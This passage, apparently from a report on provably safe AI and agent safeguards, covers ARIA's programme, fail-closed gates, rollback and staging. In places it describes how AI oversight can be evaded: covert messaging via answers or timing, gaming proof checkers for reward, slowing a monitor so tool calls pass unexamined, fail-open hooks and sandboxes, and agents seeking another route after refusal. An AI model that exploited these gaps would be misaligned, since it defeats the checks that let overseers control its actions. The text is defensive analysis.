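Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but simulating it with three springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far those springs can differ from real rubber. Losing an occasional point doesn't matter in table tennis, so the robot's success is good evidence that such models can be useful, but poor evidence that their accuracy can be guaranteed.

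Ammann concedes most of the objection about people. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for domains that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

She proposes a safeguard against an AI that might hide messages in its answers or manipulate its users. The verifier could require a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This is clever, but one commenter noted that the time an answer takes could also carry a message. Few ordinary tasks have exactly one right answer, either. There are many ways to reply politely to a complaint, for example.

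**Biology.** Dickson argues that nobody should expect provably safe machines for making DNA, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body. Ammann replies that a cautious test could be much simpler. It would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It would cover only harm that begins with a virus entering a cell, so it would miss toxins that do their damage from outside. The predictions about proteins would have to be reliable.

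Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests something more modest, an allow-list of DNA sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. Checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify and to prove correct. The board would still have to make the biological judgement, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new. Of the two suggestions, this is the one engineers could build with methods already described here.

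Hatfield-Dodds complains more broadly that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together make a significant difference, particularly if they protected power, water and computer networks from attack. That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant, which is the kind of AI most people use.

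### The British programme in 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme and the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. It began under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

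The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser.

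The programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly. First-round projects could run to their scheduled end. The team on one of them, about pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and modelled the chains mathematically.

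By December 2026 the main effort was in cybersecurity. ARIA was accepting proposals from teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about attackers. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each finished system. This is sensible because an attacker can target the parts that the proof leaves out, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs.

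ARIA still funds research on world models, and physical systems remain a later goal in Ammann's thesis, but the programme ends in late 2027. The cancelled round was the part most likely to produce the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. Verified software, however good, will not settle an argument about modelling the physical world.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs have become far easier to produce since the argument began. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. This only partly helps the defenders, because Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably get good at proving theorems. He argued that modelling and specification are harder.

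The clearest gain is that proofs can cover more of the system, as in the xv6 work described earlier. They could next cover the shim layer and the runtime, where several of the bugs turned up. The shop could extend its proof from the gate's arithmetic to the code that sends requests to the payment provider, though it would still have to trust the provider.

When proofs take little effort to produce, it is easier to experiment with assumptions. A design team could prove the car safe for braking decelerations of 6, 3 and 1 m/s² in an afternoon, compare the permitted speeds, and decide how much caution is practical. AI can also help to draft the world model and search for surprising consequences of a specification. But somebody still has to measure the road, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a wet surface provides 3 m/s².

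People still have to read the definitions, as with the refund gate, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Fermat's theorem fits in a sentence, so people can know what Anthropic proved without reading 13 million lines. A world model of a national grid does not fit in a sentence, and an error anywhere in it could make the guarantee worthless.

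More also depends on the proof checker. Dalrymple expects checked proofs to give AI systems feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is probably right, but the Lean bug shows that cheating is still possible. An AI that tries millions of candidate proofs, and earns a reward for any that the checker accepts, is well placed to find the next such bug. Running a second, independently written checker would be an easy precaution, though, as with the two email detectors, both could still make the same mistake.

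## Choosing what happens when the check fails or cannot decide

A gate with a flawless proof can still lose power, wait for a database that doesn't respond, or receive a request that its rules don't cover. The proof for the refund gate applies only when the gate has its facts and reaches a decision, so its designers also have to choose what happens when it can't decide.

### A response for each failure

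A fail-closed design refuses the action in nearly every such case, but each kind of failure takes its own preparation.

| Failure | Example at the shop | Fail-closed response |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The gate's program stops running | No payment goes out, because only the gate holds the provider's password |
| Timeout | The order database hasn't answered after two seconds | Refuse, and report that the check did not finish |
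| Missing or malformed data | The order has no payment method, or the amount isn't a number | Refuse, without guessing a value |
| Unknown action | Someone connects a gift-card tool that no rule mentions | Refuse until someone writes a rule for it |
| Conflicting rules | One rule permits the refund and another forbids it | The prohibition wins |
| Outdated policy | The gate has been unable to fetch the current rules since yesterday | Use the old rules up to a set age, then refuse |
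| Unavailable isolation | The barrier that keeps the agent away from the gate's records fails to start | Do not start the agent |

A crash is the easiest case to handle when the gate stands between the agent and the payment provider. If the gate crashes, no payment goes through, even if no programmer foresaw the crash. Many agent products instead use software that can already run every tool and only consults the check first. If the check crashes, that software can still act, so a programmer has to decide what it does when the check's answer is missing, late or unreadable. Any case the programmer overlooks may let the action through.

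If the order database takes three seconds to confirm the destination, the check has already timed out and the gate has refused the refund. A member of staff may have paid the customer by hand in the meantime, so the gate must discard the late answer. It should also tell the agent whether the rules forbid the refund or the check didn't finish. If the check didn't finish, the agent can request it again a little later without risking a double payment, because the check itself moves no money.

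In the tests of *LEANGUARD*, the gate stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and 2,323 of them came from ordinary tasks with no attack. The total included the shell commands described earlier and 1,143 financial trades. An order to buy at the market price, for example, specifies no price, so a gate cannot check whether it fits the budget. Calls can also fail because of mundane problems with data, such as the precision of a price, which caused 72 failures in the customer-service tests.

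Even so, errors of this kind caused few of the lost tasks. With the gate, agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they completed without it. A check that had failed closed was the first obstacle in only 103 of these. Most of the others required changing a record, which the read-only test did not permit.

### Why an error must not count as "no"

Suppose the shop adds a rule about disputes. If a customer's bank is already taking the money back, a refund would pay the customer twice, so the gate may permit a refund on order *o* only if

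not disputed(*o*).

Suppose the gate queries the bank's service and gets no reply. A carelessly written program records "disputed: false" because no dispute came back. The condition "not disputed" then evaluates to true, and the refund goes out because the lookup failed.

Counting every error as "true" would fix this rule and break others, such as a rule that permits a refund only if the warehouse has received the goods.

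| Rule, when its lookup fails | Error counts as "false" | Error counts as "true" | Error stays an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit if the bank has not reported a dispute | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Permit if the warehouse has received the goods | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |

Neither substitute is safe for both rules, so the evaluator needs a third value, "error", which stays "error" when negated. The right result is less clear for "or". Suppose a rule permits refunds when the goods have come back or a manager has approved, and only the lookup of the manager's approval fails. A confirmed return could reasonably be enough, but *LEANGUARD* would still refuse the refund because of the error. This strictness causes some needless refusals, but reviewers don't have to work out which errors are harmless. Cedar instead skips a rule that ends in an error, which creates the risk for "forbid"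 rules described earlier.

*Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, shows how easily people can write a check that allows actions when it fails. A user had written a script to check the actions of Cursor's built-in agent before they ran. On Windows, the data reached the script with an invisible character in front, so the script couldn't read it and its error handler returned "allow". The script had correctly refused in the user's manual tests because the test data lacked the extra character. Cursor offers a fail-closed setting for such scripts, but it wasn't a reliable safeguard here because an "allow" from an error handler looks the same as any other.

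### Documented fail-open defaults

Several widely used agent products let actions through when a check fails, according to documentation from Microsoft, Anthropic and Cursor. The table includes two kinds of protection, hooks and sandboxes. A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs before an action. It returns a number called an exit code, and 2 means "block". A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits which files and websites a command can reach.

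| Product and check | Failure | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, outside monitor | An error, or no answer within one second | The tool runs | Block the query |
| Claude Code, hook | An exit code other than 0 or 2 | The action goes ahead | Block on failure, in newer versions |
| Claude Code, sandbox | The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | Exit at startup |
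| Cursor, hook | An exit code other than 0 or 2 | The action goes ahead | Fail closed |

Microsoft's feature, which its documentation describes as a preview, sends each proposed tool call to a monitor that looks for signs of an attack. If the monitor doesn't reply in time, "the agent assumes approval", according to Microsoft's announcement. An attacker who could slow the monitor down, perhaps with a very long message, might get a tool call through unexamined.

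A Python script usually exits with code 1 when it crashes. Under the exit code rule, a crash in the check therefore has the same effect as approval in Claude Code and Cursor, unless someone has changed the default.

Cursor also mishandled hooks that finished normally but returned unreadable output. A bug report on its forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, concerns a script meant to stop the agent from publishing code. The script pasted the agent's command into a structured refusal message, and a quotation mark in the command could make that message invalid. Cursor treated an invalid refusal as permission, so the agent's wording could determine whether the command was blocked. The reply confirming the bug called failing open the wrong default for security hooks.

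A later report, *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, describes the opposite behaviour. In a May 2026 version of Cursor, an empty answer from a hook blocked the action, and the user wanted Cursor to allow it as before. If a product fails open at first, users come to rely on that in their scripts, which makes the default harder to change later.

A configuration mistake can remove a check before it runs. If one hook in a configuration file is malformed, GitHub's coding agent drops that hook, logs the problem and loads the others. In GitHub's cloud service, where the agent starts with permission to use all its tools, a typo could therefore disable a crucial check, and only someone who read the log would know.

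Claude Code's sandbox needs several settings before it fails closed. It is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux subsystem. Anthropic documents one setting that makes the program exit if the sandbox can't start. Without a second setting, the model may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but in one mode it runs without a prompt, and a general rule allowing the command also approves the retry. Agents sometimes look for another route when they are refused, as Anthropic reported of Claude in October 2026.

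Some developers choose to fail open deliberately. *Design Decisions*, which documents software connecting a security scanner to a coding tool, says the software lets text through when the configuration file is missing, the scanner is unreachable or any unexpected error occurs, among other cases. It argues that infrastructure problems should never block a developer's work and calls the scanner "a guardrail, not a gate". This position is coherent for a scanner that was never going to catch everything, but whether it is a good one depends on how much harm a refusal would do.

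### What refusals cost

Suppose each check is available 99.9% of the time and a task needs 50 checks. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 checks work is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951,

so a fail-closed gate blocks about 4.9% of tasks at least once.

| Availability of each check | Tasks blocked, 5 checks per task | Tasks blocked, 50 checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
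| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The refund agent makes only a few tool calls per complaint, so the first column of results applies to it. A coding agent that works for hours could need far more than 50 checks. Availability also falls with every service the gate relies on. If each check depends on an order database, a log and a store of rules, and each of these is up 99.9% of the time, the check works only 99.7% of the time. The share of 50-check tasks that are blocked then rises to 13.9%.

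Repeating a failed check helps a lot if failures are brief and unrelated. The chance of two failures in a row is then 0.001², or one in a million, and only about 0.005% of the 50-check tasks stay blocked. But a service that is up 99.9% of the time may be down for a single stretch of 43 minutes a month, and retrying a second later is useless during that stretch. If each task takes only a minute or so, the outage still affects only about 0.1% of the month's tasks. The 4.9% is therefore close to the worst case for the total share of tasks blocked, though a single outage blocks all the tasks it affects at the same time.

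Failing open is the cheaper choice when the expected harm is smaller than the cost of a block. Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Failing open costs *pH* on average. Failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*B*, since blocking a harmful action costs nothing. Failing open is therefore cheaper if

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*,

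which for small *p* is roughly *pH* < *B*.

Suppose blocking a valid refund costs the shop €2 in staff time and goodwill, and paying a wrong one costs €150. Failing open then looks cheaper if fewer than about 1.3% of requests are wrong. If one request in 200 is wrong, failing open costs an average of €0.75 per request and failing closed costs €1.99.

But the calculation assumes that a wrong refund still costs €150 when the gate is down. Without the gate, nothing enforces the €200 limit, so one bad request could empty the account. If the account holds €50,000, failing open is cheaper only if fewer than one request in 25,000 would do that. An attacker can also wait for an outage or cause one, so the share of bad requests on normal days is a poor guide to the share during a failure. Both corrections favour refusing refunds while the gate is down. Failing open is sensible for a check on whether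 the agent's replies sound polite, because the harm is small with or without the check.

A mistaken rejection can also cause an error that can't be undone. In *AGM*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a system for a robot that must put an exact number of cubes into a bin. After each drop, a program checks whether the cube landed where it should. If the program rejects a good drop, the robot may add an extra cube that it can't remove. The program therefore requires less evidence to accept a drop into the bin than to accept a placement on a flat surface, where the robot can pick the cube up again.

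### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is the robotaxi company's first account of what its cars did. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a person at the company, and the car waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the many requests for confirmation created a backlog.

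According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how often a wait for confirmation blocked a street.

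According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most of the reports came in after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

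SFMTA says that the city's records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to self-driving cars. It also thinks the incidents are undercounted, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

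One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block the roads that ambulances need, so the harm *B* from each further stop rises with the number of cars already stopped. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the handling of so many requests at once an "operational management failure". The default was designed for occasional, unrelated cases of uncertainty, but the power cut caused many at the same time. It also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, and the cars need a connection to get help from a person.

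Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area have more context and need fewer confirmations. This partial shift towards proceeding by default seems right for a junction where the car would stop and take its turn anyway.

### A file that was too long

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. The network uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. Every few minutes, the network receives a new file listing the features the model uses. The software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use.

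On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare added duplicate entries to a file used by its traffic software (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded its limit of 200 entries. The newer version of the software did not handle this error and stopped, so visitors to many websites got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had restored an earlier copy of the file. The limit was a sensible way to bound memory use, but nobody had decided what should happen when a file exceeded it.

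The older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away real people, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing. This is the same mistake as recording a failed dispute lookup as "false", because the customers' rules could not distinguish a missing score from a genuine zero.

Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that its software should have let the traffic through with a reasonable default classification. The formula supports this, because one more bot reading a public page usually does little harm, while a block takes a customer's website offline. The conclusion doesn't extend to the login checks Cloudflare runs for companies' internal applications. Most of those checks also failed that day, but they failed closed, so nobody got in without a successful check, and people already logged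 in could keep working. Failing open would have been much worse than a few hours of error pages.

### Alternatives to stopping or carrying on

By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a fixed order of responses for when its software can't read new settings. The software first falls back on the last settings that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If those are missing, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare also applies new settings to a small share of traffic first and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A faulty file should therefore no longer stop the whole network at once.

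Old data is safe for some checks and dangerous for others. If the order database is down, the refund gate could check destinations against last night's copy. It would then refuse refunds for today's orders, but it would also refuse refunds to any card that a thief added this morning. An old copy of the day's refund total would be too low and would let the agent exceed €2,000.

Old rules can also be too generous. If the shop discovers fraud and cuts the limit to €100, a gate that can't read the new file will keep permitting €200. Because the gate can't determine whether an unreadable file is stricter, a policy should carry an expiry date, like the chip licences described earlier, after which the gate refuses refunds. A short validity period limits how long an outdated rule can do damage, but it also makes a broken update service more likely to stop the shop's refunds.

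Reduced service keeps the harmless part of the work going. While the gate is down, the refund agent can still look up orders, answer questions and put refunds into the staff queue. Customers get prompt replies while they wait for their money, so each block causes less disruption and there is less temptation to fail open.

When an abrupt halt would do harm, the system can stop in stages. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves and resumed most of the service the next day. Software agents also need a staged stop when a task has several steps. An agent handling an exchange might refund the old item and then order the new one, and a stop between the two leaves the customer with the money but no replacement. If the gate's rules expire at noon, the shop could stop assigning new complaints at 11:30 and let the agent finish those it has begun. The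 shop can't prepare this way for a sudden crash, so the staff need a list of half-finished cases.

Passing the decision to a person works only while there are enough people to keep up with the requests. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and after an hour 600 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 15 minutes to reach an employee, although demand is only a quarter above what the team can handle. An alert on the length of the queue would give the operator time to add people or reduce the number of requests.

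The system also needs a default for the time before the person answers. A refund can remain unpaid until morning, but a car at a dark junction shouldn't stay there indefinitely. After a minute or two without an answer, it could pull over, if that's safe, where an ambulance can get past.

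## Making actions reversible and undoing them

When a shop's agent stops halfway through an exchange, someone has to finish the task or undo the part that is done. The shop has to prepare for undoing before each action runs, because afterward may be too late. For example, a copy of a file made after the agent has overwritten it preserves the wrong version. Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability.

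### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for putting something back exactly as it was:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, records the previous state in full.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

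Suppose the refund agent changes a customer's delivery address by mistake. The shop's log contains the old address, which meets the first requirement. If the agent is allowed to add addresses but not edit them, it doesn't meet the second requirement. If a courier has already left with a parcel for the wrong address, correcting the record won't bring the parcel back.

### Five classes of reversibility

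Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. They applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The examples below come from the shop.

| Class | What can be undone | Example | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Look up an order | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The exact previous state | Change an order's status | Act, then notify | 31 |
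| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Book a courier, with a €5 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a customer's account | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing | Email a customer | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4 and only 15% are in R1. Unclassified tools count as R4, which is the fail-closed choice.

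These counts are rough. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Even so, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some disagreements were about whether to count side effects such as automatic notifications. The sample included all 31 tools drafted as R1, but the review put only two tools in that class, which suggests that exact restoration is even rarer than the table indicates.

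The classes also didn't reduce interruptions when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs. Requiring approval from R2 upwards would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

Reversibility classes such as R1 are useful for deciding what to prepare before an agent acts. A saved copy can move overwriting a private file into R1, if the gate confirms that the copy exists before the agent writes. In the tests, the gate blocked the edit whenever the copy was unavailable. A saved copy can't do the same for a sent email, because the recipient will have read it.

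### Restoring without erasing later work

A restore can succeed completely and still do damage. In one set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and another writer change it afterwards, then undid the agent's edit in three ways.

| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
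| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Removes the edit and keeps the later work | Leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased that row. A test that checks only whether the database is back in its original state would have passed.

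In Git, the version-control system programmers use, the agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The standard command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the branch's history and left the agent's in place.

The shop should therefore restore as little as possible, and only after checking that the agent's value is still there. If the agent wrongly marked an order as returned and an employee has since added a note, the undo should change the status and leave the note. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database command that worked this way. It restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row. They did not test edits that arrive between the check and the restore, so the shop should do both in one indivisible step, as it did with the refund total.

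### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state, and a rollback is the return to it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use both in a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. They measure how bad a state *s* is by a severity score,

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ · alerts + *w*₂ · broken service agreements + *w*₃ · unhealthy machines,

where the weights are positive. Before each attempted repair, the system saves the current state. An agent then runs at most 20 commands, and the system compares the scores. It keeps the result if

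μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

and otherwise rolls back. In one of their examples, installing a faulty program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes the attempt and returns to 15. By induction, no series of attempts can leave the service worse than it was at the start.

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that every undo is exact. STRATUS supports the second assumption by refusing commands that have no undo and by moving files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. It keeps a list of the agent's commands and undoes the latest one first. If an agent raises the number of servers from three to five and then to eight, undoing the older change first would leave five servers instead of the original three.

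Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo for every change is not practical. Their guarantee applies only between attempts, so severity can rise during one. In one of their examples, a successful repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and customers could notice the temporary worsening. Still, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, though with models that are now old. The researchers attribute much of this improvement to the agents' freedom to try a repair, undo it and try another.

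A language-model agent also has a conversation to restore. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the working files together before each of the model's decisions. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint, then adds the note to the conversation. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, first with the whole system and then with one part left out at a time.

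| What the software restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without the note | 51.2% |
| Conversation only, with the note | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding. The abandoned changes are still in the files, so the agent works from a record that no longer matches them. Rewinding without the note was also worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent could repeat the same mistake.

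One task shows why restoring the original files is better than trying to recreate them. The agent had to catalogue some data files and leave six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. It chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote the damaged files. An agent that continued from there made replacement damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals, and it failed the task. The agent that could rewind restored the originals, changed the setting and finished.

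The gain of almost 26 points probably overstates what a typical user would see. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and after each submission it tells the agent which requirement it failed, feedback that few real tasks provide. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from other researchers, completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Rewinding covers only the working folder, so it can't undo a payment or a message sent to another service.

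### Compensation in reverse order

For effects that nobody can roll back, engineers use an older method. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database task into steps and pairing each one with a compensating step. They called such a task a saga. If the steps are *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ* and step *Tₖ* fails, the system runs the compensations

*C*ₖ₋₁, *C*ₖ₋₂, …, *C*₁.

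The steps should be undone in reverse order, as with the servers, because later steps may build on earlier ones. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to a whole agent task. The task takes effect only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise its effects are rolled back or compensated.

The gate has to permit the compensations too. If its rules let the agent book couriers but not cancel bookings, a failed task will leave a courier on the way. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the rule that authorises an action also authorises its compensation. The paper warns that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. For example, a second agent may have added another customer's parcel to the same courier booking, so cancelling the booking would strand that parcel.

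Compensation also leaves traces. A cancelled courier may cost €5, and a customer who gets a correction has still read the first email.

### Refusing actions that have no undo

A gate could look for the undo before it permits the action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that searches a hand-written list of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Each step of the undo gets a score between 0 and 1, where an exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole undo is only as good as its weakest step,

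φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ),

and the gate refuses the call if φ is below 0.80 or if it finds no undo at all.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Most got worse on the shop tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked that model's returns 150 times and its exchanges 103 times because they have outside effects, although both are ordinary customer requests.

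The airline gains are also hard to attribute to the search for an undo. A version that accepted only exact inverses gained just as much, even though it refused nearly every change because the airline list contained no exact inverses. Weak models may do better on those tasks when they change less.

A gate that blocks every irreversible action would stop a refund agent from paying any refunds. Irreversibility justifies checking an action more carefully and running it later in the task, but not forbidding it when it is the purpose of the job.

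### Staging: holding effects back until the end

Staging avoids the need to undo outward actions by delaying them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole agent task as one transaction with three phases:

1. Prepare. Changes to files go into a separate copy of the workspace, called shadow state, which the agent sees as if it were real. Messages, network requests and other outward actions wait in an outbox.
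2. Validate. The system examines everything the task would do, including which earlier results each action draws on and whether the agent has the authority for it.
3. Commit or abort. If the task passes, the file changes become real and the outbox releases its contents. If it fails, the system discards both.

The main example for Cordon is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key. A check on single calls could miss this, while Cordon can trace the message back to the log before the message is sent. Staging also helps with large effects. A clean-up command may be allowed to delete files in its own folder, but the system can't count the files it would delete until the command has run in shadow state. The system can then refuse the deletion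 if there are too many.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects occurred. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on single tool calls and filters on output, stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the tasks around weaknesses it had identified in those defences and built the stand-ins itself, so the comparison is weak evidence about how commercial products would perform. The results do support the narrower claim that some harm is visible only across a whole task.

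When a person approved every risky task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Discarding shadow state also undid changes more cleanly than repairing the real files. In 15 trials, Cordon rolled back in a median of 4 milliseconds, and every agent could resume its task. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores files that nobody has added to Git, and no agent could resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed where the agent had changed file permissions.

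Staging works only for effects that pass through the system, so a plug-in with its own network connection bypasses it. Like any delay, it is also a problem when an agent is waiting for a result. An agent can draft a closing email and leave it in the outbox, but it can't negotiate a delivery date by email if nothing is sent until the task is over. Such a task has to be split into several smaller transactions, and whatever each one releases can't be undone.

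### When nobody knows whether the action happened

If the connection drops before the payment provider replies, *LEANGUARD* keeps the money reserved and doesn't retry automatically. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software does retry.

Researchers ran 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription and making a bank transfer, and dropped the confirmation after the change had taken effect. Simple retrying caused a duplicate in 65.6% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 53.3% with two much smaller models. A more capable model didn't help, which makes sense because the software around the model did the retrying.

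The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. If the provider receives the same label twice, it acts only once and returns the first result. The provider has to support these keys, and only three of the 12 services did. When the researchers added support to the rest, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2% of the cases they could handle without a fault, and they caused no duplicates.

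*UndoBench* computed each request's label from the task and the contents of the request, so two identical requests in one task counted as the same one. Under this scheme, a customer who returned two €40 shirts from one order would get only one €40 refund. The shop should give each intended refund its own number and reuse that number only for retries.

The other remedy is to check what happened before retrying. Sah and colleagues compared this with retrying immediately on four multi-part tasks, varying when the fault occurred. None of the four services supported keys, so the comparison didn't include them.

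| When the fault occurs | Recovered by retrying at once | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking what a request has already done before repeating it makes no difference if nothing has happened yet, and helps a lot if the whole change has gone through. Half-finished changes are the hardest case, because repeating the request and leaving it alone both give the wrong result. Checking led to success in only one of the four half-finished tasks, a cloud deployment whose new service appeared in a public list. In another, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file behind, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

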